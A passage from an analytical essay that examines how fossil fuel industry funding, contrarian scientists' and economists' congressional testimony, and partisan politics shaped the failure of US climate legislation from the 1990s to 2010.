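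The most damaging document is a December 1995 draft called *Predicting Future Climate Change: A Primer*, which the coalition's own scientific advisers sent it. According to Brulle, the draft showed that virtually all the contrarians' scientific arguments were false and that human-driven climate change was an established fact. The second part of his paraphrase may be a little too strong, since it makes industry's advisers more certain than the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change was that month. But the coalition did go on promoting doubts after its own experts had told it that the contrarian theories did not hold up.

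It also joined critics in accusing Ben Santer, the lead author of the panel's chapter on human influence on the climate, of removing references to uncertainty for political reasons. The panel's chair defended him, and delegates to the next climate talks largely dismissed the charges. The oil company BP left the coalition in October 1996.

O'Keefe testified to a Senate committee in July 1997, about a year and a half after the draft. His testimony would be a good place to look for a case of industry knowingly misleading Congress about science, but the part that has attracted attention is his claim that the planned climate treaty would destroy hundreds of thousands of jobs. He made the false scientific claim in the *Washington Post* that year, when he wrote that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had not yet distinguished human-induced changes from natural variation.

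In December 1997, governments agreed the Kyoto Protocol, a treaty that required industrialised countries to cut their emissions. The Senate had not ratified it by April 1998, when Joe Walker of the American Petroleum Institute circulated a draft plan to a team that included people from Exxon, Chevron, the electricity company Southern Company, the Marshall Institute and several other conservative groups. Someone leaked the draft the same month, according to Climate Files' *1998 American Petroleum Institute Global Climate Science Communications Team Action Plan*.

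The *Global Climate Science Communications Action Plan* (Walker, 1998) defined victory as average citizens recognising uncertainties in climate science and media coverage reflecting "balance on climate science". It cited a survey of 1,100 "informed Americans", in which 58% said they were more likely to oppose the treaty after hearing that some scientists thought the evidence for a human cause was insufficient.

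The team wanted to recruit five scientists who were "new faces", without a long history in the debate, and train them to talk to the media. It budgeted $600,000 for the media programme, not counting advertising, and $5 million over at least two years for a data centre as an alternative to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Companies would lend the centre its first staff, and the centre could give grants "for advocacy on climate science". Another $300,000 would pay for outreach to members of Congress, state officials, business leaders and schools.

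Congress was important to this plan. The team wanted to brief members on the science by August 1998, equip them to raise serious questions about the treaty, and count how many had seen its materials. The data centre would also look for ways to put friendly scientists' views before Congress. Walker never mentioned hearings or testimony, though an invitation to testify would have been an obvious way to do this. He wanted the five new scientists for the press.

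His draft also fits poorly with the idea of a single, unbroken campaign against climate science from 1989. Walker complained that industry had "ceded the science and fought on the economic issues". He had reason to exaggerate because he was asking for money, and the coalition had disputed the science for years. Still, spending in 1997 supports him. That autumn the coalition and several trade associations launched a $13 million campaign against the treaty, which mostly warned that it would raise gasoline prices and harm the economy. Walker wanted $2 million for his plan through November 1998. It is uncertain how much of it anyone funded. A former coalition official recalled that companies had little interest in another campaign that year because they expected the Senate to block the treaty anyway.

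These documents show that companies and trade groups planned to make the public and Congress less sure of the science. The documents offer only circumstantial support for the narrower claim that industry planned to place contrarian scientists at hearings.

### Who paid which scientist

Most of the evidence about individual scientists comes from their critics. Dunlap and Brulle (2020), in *Sources and Amplifiers of Climate Change Denial*, name Michaels, Singer and Willie Soon as contrarians who received money directly from companies or trade associations, but they give no amounts. ExxonMobil funded Soon's research at the Smithsonian Institution, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Climate Deception Dossiers* (2015). Kathy Mulvey, who runs a campaign for the same advocacy group, went through the records of the Energy Department's working group in Mulvey (2025), in *Who Wrote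 the Trump Administration’s Flawed Climate Report?*

The table separates research grants, fees and honorary board seats because they are quite different. A dash means the source gives no amount.

| Scientist | Payment or tie | Payer or institution | Amount and date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michaels | Direct funding | Companies or trade associations | — | Dunlap and Brulle |
| Michaels | Senior fellowship | Cato Institute | 1990s | McCright and Dunlap |
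| Singer | Direct funding | Companies or trade associations | — | Dunlap and Brulle |
| Singer | Fellowships | Heritage Foundation, Hoover Institution | 1990s | McCright and Dunlap |
| Lindzen | Seat on science advisory board | Marshall Institute | 1990s | McCright and Dunlap |
| Soon | Creditor in a bankruptcy | Peabody Energy, a coal company | 2016 | Mulvey |
| Spencer | Fee as expert witness in a Minnesota state hearing | Peabody Energy | $4,000; in 2016 bankruptcy filings | Mulvey |
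| Curry | Fee for an expert report in a court case | State of Montana | At least $30,000 | Mulvey |
| Christy | Ties to think tanks with industry funding | Heartland Institute, Cato Institute and others | — | Mulvey |

None of the payments with a stated purpose was a fee for testifying to Congress. Spencer's comes closest, because a coal company paid him to be a witness, but he testified in a state proceeding about the damage carbon dioxide does. Experts usually charge for that kind of work. A state government paid Curry to help defend it against a lawsuit by young people, but did not use her testimony. Her consulting firm also has fossil fuel companies as clients, which gives her a more ordinary financial interest.

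Lindzen's seat on the Marshall Institute's board shows where his sympathies lay, but not that he profited. His place on the coal-backed panel in Minnesota links him more closely to industry, but it had nothing to do with a congressional hearing.

The evidence that industry used Christy is thin. Mulvey connects him with six think tanks and notes that ExxonMobil's top lobbyist recommended him for a federal climate role in the early 2000s. The recommendation shows that the lobbyist liked his views, but Mulvey shows no payment to him. Her organisation is suing over the working group he served on, so she would have had good reason to report one.

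Money given to a think tank is hard to trace to one person's opinions. ExxonMobil gave the Hoover Institution $430,000 between 1998 and 2019, or about $20,000 a year, which would not cover one researcher's salary. Corporate donations may have had more effect elsewhere, such as at the American Enterprise Institute, which received millions from ExxonMobil. Even so, a gift to a large institution is much weaker evidence about one of its fellows than a grant for that fellow's own research.

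The coalition's dealings with contrarians are uncertain too. Brulle says it is unclear whether the coalition funded contrarian scientists to write reports or sign editorials. Later in the same article, he says the coalition clearly paid individuals to promote its positions in editorials as credible "third party" spokespersons. The statements are consistent only if those individuals were not the scientists, and the plan he cites for the second statement did call for an economist. His best evidence of a link to the scientists is an application in which Singer sought money for work that Brulle describes as undermining climate science. The application doesn't show that the coalition gave Singer any money.

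### The economists whom the oil industry hired

Payments to economists are much easier to trace through to hearings and votes. In *Weaponizing economics*, the historian Franta (2021) follows consultants at the firm Charles River Associates from 1991 onwards. The best known was David Montgomery, the economist on the House Science Committee's panel in 2011. He had worked for the Congressional Budget Office and the government's Energy Information Administration before the American Petroleum Institute began commissioning studies from him.

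In the first of these, in 1991, Montgomery estimated that cutting carbon dioxide emissions by 20% would need a tax of $200 a ton and would lower national output by 1.7% by 2020. He claimed that avoiding global warming would bring no economic gain until 2100, and that even then the damage from warming would never exceed 0.5% of output. The group's later models left out the benefits of avoiding warming altogether.

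The 1997 study of the proposed climate treaty shows how the models worked. Montgomery, Paul Bernstein and Thomas Rutherford described an economy with three inputs: labour, capital and energy. They assumed that the economy was already performing as well as it could, so any limit on emissions had to make it poorer. In the model, people cut emissions mainly by using less energy, and the economists calculated how far its price would have to rise to make them do so. The price could rise no higher than that of a clean energy source, which they assumed would cost six times as much as fossil fuel, or four times in a more hopeful case, and would never get cheaper. The resulting carbon price was $200 to $350 a ton in 2010 and $430 to $580 in 2030.

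A climate policy that costs $100 billion is worth the money if it prevents $150 billion of damage, but not if it prevents only $40 billion. A model that counts only costs gives the same answer in both cases. Such a model can still help identify the cheaper of two policies that cut emissions by the same amount, because their climate benefits are about equal. Bernstein later told Franta that people should have used the models this way. He had "a big problem" with clients who used the reports to argue for doing nothing.

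The institute's staff took the results to Congress and the press. In 1997 Montgomery testified to a Senate subcommittee chaired by Chuck Hagel, a Nebraska Republican, and to a House Science subcommittee. The president of the National Association of Manufacturers also cited the firm's work at a hearing. Hagel then quoted the figures in the Senate to support his resolution against the treaty, calling Charles River Associates "a leading economic modeling firm". He did not mention that the oil industry had paid for the study or that it had left out the benefits.

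Other members did the same for almost twenty years. Virginia Foxx, a North Carolina Republican, called the firm "independent" in 2009 while arguing against a cap-and-trade bill, which would have limited total emissions and let companies trade permits to emit. Inhofe repeatedly used its estimates against climate proposals from 2004 to 2015. In 2013 he told the Senate that, to his knowledge, no one had challenged the firm.

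This closely resembles the process that scholars of manufactured doubt describe, except that the experts did not need to dispute the climate science. Montgomery, who did not dispute it in 2011, is a clear example of a witness who was industry-funded but not a contrarian about the science.

In the economists' defence, their reports acknowledged the institute's funding, so a member who opened one could have seen who paid for it. Bernstein told Franta that the work was not entirely outside the mainstream and that a group at MIT had done similar modelling, although fossil fuel companies fund that group too. Franta also has an interest in the matter, since he has been a consulting expert in climate litigation and says his findings may be relevant to it. None of this makes up for leaving out the benefits. A senator who heard that a treaty would cost the economy 1% of its growth needed to know that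 the figure excluded the damage the treaty was meant to prevent.

### Whether the opinion came before the money

The evidence mostly suggests that companies looked for scientists who already agreed with them, rather than paying scientists to change their minds and testify dishonestly. The testimony may therefore have been perfectly sincere, although Congress still got a distorted picture of the field.

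Nierenberg is the clearest case. In 1983 he wrote the summary of a National Academy of Sciences report on carbon dioxide, in which he concluded that it was probably wiser not to act aggressively yet. He co-founded the Marshall Institute in 1984, five years before industry formed the Global Climate Coalition. When he told Rohrabacher's subcommittee in 1995 that the country could afford to wait, he had held that opinion for at least twelve years. Singer's application for funding suggests that he also held his view before he sought the money, since people usually adopt a view before applying for money to promote it.

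Even strong critics of the contrarians partly accept this. Dunlap and Brulle say that direct payments gave Michaels, Singer and Soon an economic motive, but they consider contrarian scientists mainly ideological because nearly all of them believe in free markets and fear regulation. They attribute Lindzen's dissent to an ingrained habit of opposing mainstream views. These are guesses about motives, and the scientists might well reject them, but they are significant coming from two scholars who think the campaign has been a powerful obstacle to climate policy.

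Muller took Koch money and then confirmed the existing temperature records, which is evidence against the idea that funders get the answers they pay for.

The economists are again the best-documented case. Bernstein, a former insider, thinks the American Petroleum Institute hired the firm because it knew in advance that the firm's models would show a cost. The institute could choose economists whose ordinary methods produced a useful answer, pay for a steady supply of their reports, and leave others to fund other kinds of study. It had no need to tamper with the results or ask anyone to lie. Later research has found that industry lobbying and contrarian testimony rose together, but this would happen whether the money changed opinions or only amplified them.

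A 1978 handbook for regulated industries, *The Regulation Game* by Bruce Owen and Ronald Braeutigam, advised firms to identify the leading experts in a field and hire them as consultants or give them research grants. This would at least make the experts less likely to testify against the firm. The handbook added that they "must not recognize that they have lost their objectivity", so a witness's sincerity is little evidence against this kind of influence. But the advice was about the leading experts, and fossil fuel companies never came close to hiring most of the leading climate scientists. Hansen, Mahlman, Emanuel and Mann all testified about the risk.

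## The contrarian witnesses' own case for being heard

A witness may be sincere and still not deserve a committee's time. Besides disputing the mainstream account of warming, Lindzen, Christy, Michaels and Curry told Congress why it needed to hear from people like them. They said that science advances by dissent and that legislators should hear the strongest objection before imposing large costs. They also argued that mainstream scientists have funders too, on the assumption that funding cannot settle who is right. These arguments all have some merit, but they don't justify giving dissenters half the seats on a panel, let alone three-quarters.

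### What they said the dispute was about

Lindzen complained that most people, including policymakers, did not know what the scientists were arguing about. In *Global Warming*, Lindzen (2010) told Brian Baird's House subcommittee that the scientists were arguing only about how much warming carbon dioxide would cause and whether that warming would lead to the predicted catastrophes.

His answer turned on feedback. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would by itself warm the planet by about 1°C. Water vapour and clouds then respond to that warming and either add to it or offset it. Lindzen wrote the result as

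ΔT = ΔT₀ / (1 − f)

where ΔT₀ is the original 1°C and f is the strength of the feedback. If f is 0.5, the warming doubles to 2°C, the bottom of the IPCC's range in 2007. Lindzen estimated from satellite measurements that f was about −0.6, which cuts the warming to about 0.7°C. A member of Congress could therefore accept the greenhouse effect and still see no need for a law, provided Lindzen was right about clouds and water vapour.

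Michaels told the same hearing that human influence on the climate was obvious and that only its size mattered. He started with the 0.70°C of warming since 1950 and subtracted the parts he attributed to faulty measurements, stratospheric water vapour and soot. That left at most 0.31°C, or 44%, for greenhouse gases, so he concluded that the EPA was wrong to blame them for most of the warming. Ben Santer, who was on the same panel, accused Michaels of cherry-picking, according to Nature.

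Christy wanted Congress to treat climate models as hypotheses and reject them if they failed a test. *Testimony of John R. Christy* (2017) reports that the average model showed the tropics warming by 0.27°C per decade, while observations showed 0.11°C. He was right to want tests, but a model that fails one test can still pass others. Mann told the same hearing that a 1989 model had predicted the geographical pattern of warming remarkably well. A comment published by Science Feedback added that an imperfect model, like an imperfect map, is better than none.

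In *Statement to the Committee on Science, Space and Technology*, Curry (2017) distinguished disbelief (thinking a claim false) from nonbelief (suspending judgement). She used the distinction to defend Scott Pruitt, then head of the EPA, who had said he would not agree that human activity was a primary contributor to warming. Suspending judgement makes sense when the evidence is fairly even. In Climate Feedback's *Scientists’ reactions to House Science Committee hearing*, the climate scientist Timothy Osborn replied that the evidence was not even, because assessments that took natural causes into account had consistently found greenhouse gases to be the dominant cause of warming.

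### Whether science needs dissent at a hearing

Christy called consensus "a political notion, not a scientific notion". Curry made the argument at greater length, saying that science works best when rival hypotheses compete. She said that climate scientists had promoted one hypothesis to a ruling theory too soon, so some questions never got asked.

She borrowed part of her argument from the philosopher Thomas Kelly. As more people endorse a claim, their belief in it can come to outweigh the original evidence. Suppose a thousand scientists accept a human cause because they trust the IPCC. A legislator who treats these as a thousand separate opinions is mostly counting the IPCC's opinion over and over. This is a good reason to be careful with head counts such as Mann's 97%, but it doesn't apply to the specialists who worked on the evidence themselves. A legislator who can't assess that evidence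 has to rely on someone else's judgment, even when siding with a dissenter.

Lindzen had taken part in the IPCC process he criticized. Lindzen (1997), in *Statement Concerning Global Warming*, told senators that the IPCC had listed him as a contributor against his wishes. He said that nobody had asked him, or the vast majority of contributors and reviewers, whether they agreed even with the small sections they had commented on. Lindzen (2001), in *Testimony of Richard S. Lindzen*, said that he had worked on a chapter that found numerous problems with how models handled clouds and water vapour. The official summary reduced the chapter to one sentence about how understanding had improved.

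That is a serious complaint about the summary, but the IPCC had let Lindzen help write the chapter, and Christy was a lead author of the same assessment. By Lindzen's own account, at least one official body had given dissent a fair hearing. He was one of 11 scientists who compiled a National Academy of Sciences report on climate change in 2001. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Why The “Sense Of Congress On Climate Change” Provision Should Be Stripped* quotes him writing in the *Wall Street Journal* that the academy never asks participants to agree on everything and that the full report had represented the "span of views".

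Mann (2017), in *Testimony of Dr. Michael E. Mann*, rejected the idea that his field enforced a dogma. He said scientists gain little by repeating what everyone knows, because leading journals look for new work. He had recently co-written a paper that disagreed with NOAA scientists over whether warming had slowed in the early 2000s. He thought good-faith scientific debate belonged in the peer-reviewed literature, at scientific meetings and in seminars. In the same testimony, he called Curry a "climate science denier", which gave some support to her complaint that dissenters could expect that label.

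Dissent helps science when other specialists can check it and the dissenter has to answer them. A five-minute statement followed by questions from politicians allows little of either. Still, Mann's answer isn't enough for Congress, whose members don't read the journals and need someone to tell them what scientists still dispute. Either a critic or a candid mainstream witness can do this well.

### Hearing the objection before paying for the policy

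Christy (2009) told the House Ways and Means Committee that the proposals so far would make energy much more expensive, especially for the poorest, and have little effect on the climate. By his calculation, even a thousand new nuclear plants would lower temperatures by only 0.07°C by 2050 and 0.15°C by 2100. Lindzen compared the Kyoto Protocol to an insurance policy that costs more than the damage it insures against and covers only a small part of it.

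Legislators, including those who fully accept the mainstream science, should hear this kind of objection before they vote. But warming comes from so many sources that almost any single measure will look too small to matter, and every country could use the same calculation to excuse itself from acting.

The contrarians also assumed too readily that uncertainty was a reason to wait. Mann cited the economist Martin Weitzman, who argued that a small chance of enormous damage is a reason to do more, and Curry had cited Weitzman too. Curry (2010), in *Statement to the Subcommittee on Energy and Environment*, told Baird's subcommittee that people might see uncertainty as a reason either to delay or to act, and that scientists had not adequately explored the plausible worst case. She did not think the threat looked existential this century. But if the worst case needed more study, the strongest objection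 to the IPCC's estimates might have been that they were too low. A chair who wanted to test the estimates would have looked for critics who thought they were too low as well as critics who thought they were too high.

Committees can also hear dissent without giving it most of the panel. House Science Committee captions show that at Baird's hearing, Lindzen sat with Ralph Cicerone, president of the National Academy of Sciences, and the scientists Gerald Meehl and Heidi Cullen. Michaels sat with Santer, Richard Alley and Richard Feely. With one seat in four, Lindzen still submitted more than 40 slides for the record, and Michaels still argued with Santer.

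Members could have heard the case against the cap-and-trade bill before the House passed it in June 2009. Christy gave his warning about energy prices that February, and Michaels testified to another House subcommittee the same month, according to Climate Files. This answers an objection a contrarian might raise, that the 2010 hearing, which Nature called "utterly irrelevant" to legislation, came too late.

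### Who pays the mainstream

Lindzen thought government money created its own bias. He told senators in 2001 that scientists want the public to see their work as relevant because they expect support to follow, and that relevance had come to mean "alarming the public". At MIT, he said, meteorologists, oceanographers and hydrologists had all become "climate scientists". Michaels said no group of scientists had ever told the House that their field got too much attention and that the money should go elsewhere.

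Michaels tried to measure the bias. He reasoned that if the existing forecasts were unbiased, new findings should be better or worse than expected about equally often, like coin tosses. He went through 13 months of *Nature* and *Science* and found more than 80 papers that made the outlook worse and 11 that made it better. He put the odds of a split this uneven happening by chance at less than one in 10¹⁷. The odds are closer to one in 10¹⁴, but the difference doesn't affect his argument.

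The lopsided count needs explaining, and editors may well prefer alarming papers. Medical researchers and economists worry about publication bias too. But the coin test works only if the earlier forecasts were about right. If they had been too mild, honest scientists would also have published mostly bad news. Michaels also classified the papers himself, and he had a strong opinion about what they would show.

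Grants also give scientists a reason not to declare their field's main question settled, because doing so weakens their case for more research money. Anyone who could show that warming was harmless would become famous. Scientific societies don't all depend on the same government, and Mann also pointed out that those in all the industrial nations accepted human-caused warming.

Funding can't settle whether a witness is right, and that holds for Lindzen's money from a coal company as well as Mann's federal grants. The contrarians could not consistently defend themselves on this ground and then dismiss mainstream scientists because of their grants. Members of Congress still need to know who pays a witness, since many of them can't judge the science for themselves. In 2018 a judge hearing a case against fossil fuel companies asked Lindzen about his connections, and Lindzen disclosed payments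 from a coal company and two think tanks, according to DeSmog's *Richard Lindzen*.

### Christy's red team

A red team is a group that an organisation sets up to attack its own plan or system to find weaknesses. Christy proposed one for climate science to a House Energy and Commerce subcommittee in September 2012, and repeated the proposal in his 2017 testimony. Congress would use 5 to 10% of the money it gave to the IPCC to pay a group of well-credentialed scientists to write a rival assessment. Panels of other scientists with experience of the issues would decide on the funding, and the climate "establishment", as he called it, would have no say in it.

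Some of the work Christy proposed would be useful to anyone, such as an independent evaluation of the models and a thorough discussion of uncertainty. But he also wanted the team to cover evidence for low climate sensitivity and the benefits of more carbon dioxide, and he did not ask for evidence of high sensitivity. He told the committee in 2017 that he expected such a team to reach very different conclusions from the official panels. His plan was open to the same criticism he made of the IPCC, that it selected people who already agreed with each other.

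Curry supported red teams too, and she had taken part in two exchanges that were better models. In 2014, when the American Physical Society (APS) was reconsidering its statement on climate change, a committee of physicists with no particular expertise in climate prepared questions about the latest IPCC report. They put them to six climate scientists: Isaac Held, Santer, William Collins, Curry, Lindzen and Christy. The society then published the whole transcript. The last three were well-known critics of the consensus, so critics had half the seats. That share is easier to defend there than in Congress, because the physicists asking the questions were much better able than most politicians to follow the answers and notice a bad one.

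The other was Climate Dialogue, a Dutch government-backed website that ran six written debates. Invited scientists wrote essays and replied to one another. The editors then summarised where the scientists agreed and disagreed, a step that congressional hearings usually lack.

In *Discussion thread*, Curry (2017) described the 2017 hearing as "sort of a red team exercise", with the IPCC report as the original blue team (the defenders) and herself, Christy and Pielke as the red team. Other scientists then published criticisms of the red team's testimony, and Curry answered some of them on her blog. She thought this exchange was very useful, but the scientists had to carry on much of it elsewhere after the hearing ended.

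### The letters from Barton and Grijalva

Members of both parties have investigated scientists whose conclusions they disliked. In 2005 Joe Barton, who chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee, demanded extensive material from Mann and his co-authors on the hockey stick graph. According to Popular Science's *The Battle Over Climate Science*, this included details of their working procedures, computer programs and past funding. Mann later told Congress that Barton had also demanded all of his personal emails and correspondence with other scientists. He believed Barton was looking for anything that might discredit the graph.

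David Schnare of the American Tradition Institute, a conservative think tank that sued for climate scientists' correspondence, defended such demands, saying that citizens have a right to know how the government spends their money and that scientists who object shouldn't work for government institutions. The argument is fairly strong for data and computer code, which other researchers need to check a result, but much weaker for private letters. According to the Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works, Mann's reply to Barton appears in the record of the September 2005 hearing at which Crichton testified. Mann said that President Bush's own science office had supported him.

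Scientists were better placed than Barton to judge the graph. In 2006 the National Academies reviewed temperature reconstructions, and Curry described the review as critical of them. She said sceptics thought the review had brought down a house of cards, while a climate scientist might think it had loosened only a few pieces of a jigsaw.

Raúl Grijalva, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to seven universities in 2015 about Christy, Curry, Pielke and others, then withdrew his request for their correspondence. Barton was more threatening, because he led a committee that could issue subpoenas and Grijalva was in the minority. Grijalva also had a better reason to ask about money, since the people he asked about had advised Congress and the House forms did not cover private grants. But his request for their correspondence was no easier to justify than a demand for Mann's. Each man also chose his targets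 from one side of the debate. If every witness had been required to disclose private research funding, Grijalva would have learned most of what he needed without singling anyone out.

Such inquiries can also make people less willing to testify before Congress. Gavin Schmidt, a NASA climate modeller, told Popular Science that harassment discouraged scientists from speaking about their work, though few had left the field because of it. At the 2017 hearing, Pielke called for a "bipartisan truce" on investigating individual researchers, according to Eos, the news magazine of the American Geophysical Union. Mann had disagreed with him for much of the hearing but supported the idea.

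## The case that party politics and cost, not testimony, stopped climate bills

A third view is that testimony mattered very little to Congress, despite what the contrarians' critics and defenders both assume. On this view, members heard the mainstream science clearly enough, and climate bills failed because they threatened to raise energy prices and could not win enough Republican votes.

### What speakers disagreed about, 2005–2008

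*Where Does Political Polarization Come From?* (Fisher, Waggle and Leifeld, 2012) provides the best evidence that science was not the main obstacle. It analyses 71 climate hearings held over four years, with Republicans controlling Congress for the first two years and Democrats for the last two. The researchers went through nearly 1,100 oral and written testimonies, including those of members of Congress, and noted whenever a speaker agreed or disagreed with one of eight propositions. For each proposition, they drew a network linking speakers who took the same position, with those who had argued both ways in the middle. They left out question time, when much of the arguing happens.

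They reported four of the propositions in detail. The table gives the share of statements that disagreed with each.

| Proposition | 2005–06 | 2007–08 |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change is real and human-caused | 23% | 11% |
| Greenhouse gases cause climate change | 19% | 4% |
| Legislation should regulate carbon dioxide | 41% | 16% |
| Regulating carbon dioxide will not hurt the economy | 64% | 42% |

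(The 41% may be a mistake, since the paper's own count of 45 statements for regulation and 22 against gives 33%.)

By 2007–08, only two of the 72 speakers who discussed greenhouse gases denied that the gases cause climate change. The two were the chief executive of the coal company Murray Energy and a Republican representative. Fisher and colleagues concluded that the science no longer polarised Congress.

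That goes too far, because the number of statements denying a human cause barely fell, from 22 to 19. The percentage of statements denying it halved because the number affirming it doubled, from 76 to 150, after Democrats gained control of the committees and of who was invited to testify. Republican members also fell from 24% of the speakers in the first Congress to 5% in the second. The doubters may not have changed their minds. An earlier study by Park, Liu and Vedlitz, which the paper cites, found that testimony was more likely to challenge the science when Republicans ran Congress.

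Opposition to regulating carbon dioxide fell at least as steeply as doubt that humans cause climate change, and ended not far above it, so the figures don't show a clean split between settled science and disputed policy. The exception was the economy, which stayed divisive. It was the most disputed of the four subjects under both parties, so a change in which party invited the witnesses can't explain why.

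The researchers still saw scientific dissent as an obstacle. Sceptical scientists made up about half of the speakers who disputed the science, and the researchers argued that Congress would pass no comprehensive law while debates about science continued to "mask" the real disagreement over cost. For example, a member who worried about electricity prices could argue about temperature records instead.

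### Why more evidence did not settle the matter

In *Intractable Debate*, Meyer (2006) compared the transcripts of three hearings: one on research priorities in October 1991, Rohrabacher's 1995 hearing on climate models, and Inhofe's 2005 hearing, where Crichton testified. He chose them "somewhat haphazardly", so they can illustrate a pattern but not show how common it was.

The 1991 witnesses were Mahlman, Lindzen and Ralph Cicerone, then a professor at the University of California, Irvine. They disagreed about how serious climate change would be, but all of them wanted more research. Mahlman said society would need detailed predictions faster than scientists could supply them. Lindzen expected better theory and models to show little to worry about. Cicerone thought it was dangerous to understand such a complex system so poorly. All three agreed that the existing models could not guide policy,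 and that useful answers would come within about ten years.

Uncertainty suited nearly everyone in the room because it gave the scientists a reason to ask for research money and the politicians a reason to wait. Don Ritter of Pennsylvania did not want to "put the policy cart before the science horse". George Brown, who was absent, complained in writing that scientific uncertainty had become "an operational synonym for inaction". Only one of the three witnesses was a contrarian, but a member who wanted to delay in 1991 could have quoted any of them.

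By 2005 scientists knew much more about the climate, but the witnesses were now arguing about what counted as good science. Crichton and Gray said science had to be verifiable and replicable, and that climate models might therefore never be useful for policy. Sandalow and another witness, Richard Benedick, relied on peer review, as did the Democratic senators Barbara Boxer and Hillary Clinton. New findings could not end this argument, because each side had its own test for which findings to accept.

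Meyer thinks hearings make such disputes worse because listeners assume that every expert is objective, so when two experts contradict each other, their claims cancel out. Critics say industry wanted roughly this effect from contrarian witnesses, though in Meyer's account it happens whether or not anyone plans it. He would rather Congress got its science from reports by a neutral body like the former Office of Technology Assessment. The office's 1994 report on climate models covered many of the same uncertainties without the dispute. He concedes that it was hard to tell how much its reports affected policy.

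Mahlman made a better point in 1991, when he told members that every decision they made seemed to have "equivalent or greater uncertainties". Congress regularly passes budgets and tax laws without knowing what they will do to the economy. If members demanded more certainty about the climate than about anything else, something besides uncertainty was probably holding them back.

### The insiders' bargain of 2009

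Congress looked most likely to pass a climate law in 2009, when Democrats held the White House and both chambers. In June the House voted 219 to 212 to pass the Waxman–Markey bill, formally the American Clean Energy and Security Act, which would have set up a national cap-and-trade system. In July 2010 Harry Reid, the Democratic leader in the Senate, gave up on passing a version, and the Senate never voted on one.

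*Naming the Problem* (Skocpol, 2013) compares this failure with the health reform that the same Congress passed in March 2010. Skocpol, a political scientist at Harvard, thinks the climate campaigners prepared for the wrong kind of politics. They focused on the US Climate Action Partnership, in which more than two dozen chief executives and the leaders of large environmental groups negotiated a plan for Congress. Members paid $100,000 a year. The environmentalists assumed that business support would bring Republican votes.

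The bargain favoured the companies, because a company could win good terms inside the partnership and still belong to a trade association that lobbied against the result. The environmental groups had no alternative, so they kept making concessions, but the Republican votes never came.

There was also little organised support outside Washington. The Clean Energy Works campaign spent about $50 million on advertising and sent some 200 organisers to 28 states, but it started only after the House had voted. Its advertisements promised better jobs and less pollution without explaining how the law would work. In a national poll in May 2009, 24% of people said they understood what "cap and trade" meant. Opponents called it "cap and tax" and said it would cost each family up to $3,100 a year.

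The health campaigners had built a coalition of unions, consumer organisations and community groups, with $47 million and local partners across the country. In January 2010, a Republican won a special Senate election in Massachusetts, which put both bills in danger. The coalition pressed wavering Democrats to pass the health bill, but nobody did the same for the climate bill.

The comparison probably overstates the power of local organising. Democrats passed health reform with only one House Republican vote and could have passed it with none. Forty-four House Democrats voted against Waxman–Markey, so it needed the votes of the eight Republicans who supported it. A climate coalition as good as the health one would still have had to win over Democrats from coal states, or Republicans who were afraid of their own activists.

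Those activists are the other half of Skocpol's explanation. The Tea Party, a conservative protest movement that appeared in early 2009, soon had about 900 local groups. It and wealthy donors backed primary challengers to Republican incumbents who seemed willing to compromise. Mike Castle of Delaware, who had supported cap-and-trade, lost his Senate primary. McCain, who had sponsored climate bills, faced a primary challenge from a conservative radio host in 2010 and did not help the Senate effort.

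But Republicans had begun to turn against environmental laws long before this. The League of Conservation Voters, an environmental group, scores members of Congress from 0 to 100 on selected votes. The average gap between the parties was 29 points in 1990, 63.5 in 2000 and 73.5 in 2010. Some of the increase may come from the League's choice of votes, since it included more climate votes from the 1990s onwards. Still, most of the widening came before the Tea Party existed, and McCain's score had fallen sharply by 2007. The Tea Party made compromise riskier for Republicans who might still have considered it.

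### Sixty votes, coal and the recession

Senators can block most bills by filibuster, which means refusing to let debate end, and ending a filibuster takes 60 of the 100 senators. Three climate bills reached a Senate vote between 2003 and 2008, and none received more than 48 votes.

At the end of 2009, Democrats and their allies held exactly the 60 Senate seats needed to overcome a filibuster. In the House, about 17% of Democrats had voted against Waxman–Markey. If Democratic senators had defected at the same rate, the bill would have lost about ten votes and needed ten Republicans to replace them. No Republican senator ended up supporting any version.

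According to Skocpol, everyone knew from the start that a group of Democrats would vote no because they came from states that produced coal or oil, or whose homes and businesses ran on coal-fired electricity. These members didn't have to doubt the science to oppose the bill. In 2005–06 Fisher and colleagues recorded Barack Obama, then a Democratic senator, saying that regulating carbon dioxide would harm the coal industry in Illinois.

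The recession is a weaker explanation than it first seems, because health reform was just as sweeping and passed in the same downturn. Brulle and two colleagues, whose work Skocpol cites, tracked public concern about climate change from 2002 to 2010 and found that the economy had only a modest effect. Statements and votes by party politicians had the largest effect, and science news had no significant effect. However, the study measured public concern rather than senators' reasons, and a recession certainly makes a warning about lost jobs more frightening.

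Energy prices already worried Democrats before the financial crisis. Guber, Bohr and Dunlap (*'Time to Wake Up'*, 2020) used software to sort 2,727 congressional floor speeches from 1996 to 2015 by topic, based on which words appeared together. When the Senate debated a cap-and-trade bill in June 2008, gasoline cost nearly $4 a gallon, and Democrats stayed largely silent while Republicans attacked. Over the whole period, speeches about cap-and-trade overlapped little with speeches denying climate change. The researchers suggest that Republicans may have found it easier to block the policy on economic grounds. Riley Dunlap, one of the three, had earlier done much to establish the case against the doubt campaign.

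### Whether the doubt campaign created the partisanship

However, the campaign to manufacture doubt could have produced both the fear of cost and the partisanship, so it may be a mistake to treat politics as a separate cause. This argument is strongest for cost. Members of Congress quoted Charles River Associates' cost estimates for almost twenty years. Mobil also printed the firm's 1997 figures in newspaper advertisements before the Kyoto talks without saying, as Franta (2017) points out, who had paid for them. A senator who later voted against a climate bill because of its price may have been relying on such estimates. Still, coal-state members had real jobs and electricity bills at stake, and would have worried about them without any consultants.

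Skocpol herself thinks that conservatives deliberately stoked doubt among Republican voters. She cites a study of 141 books that played down environmental problems, 130 of which had links to conservative think tanks. She also describes how Fox News changed its coverage in February 2007, when a new Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change report and Al Gore's film *An Inconvenient Truth* were both in the news, and within days was presenting climate science as a hoax or a left-wing religion. Doubt among Republican voters then rose sharply, two years before the Tea Party appeared.

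Once a party has adopted a position, facts may do little to change it. *Partisan Cueing and Polarization in Public Opinion About Climate Change* (2021) describes climate change as an issue that once seemed to demand expertise but now prompts a familiar partisan reaction, "immune to rational argument". If the doubt campaign helped cause that reaction, it worked through party politics, which is then not a rival explanation. But the evidence that the campaign had this effect is mostly about books, television and talk radio, and doesn't show that contrarian testimony at hearings made much difference.

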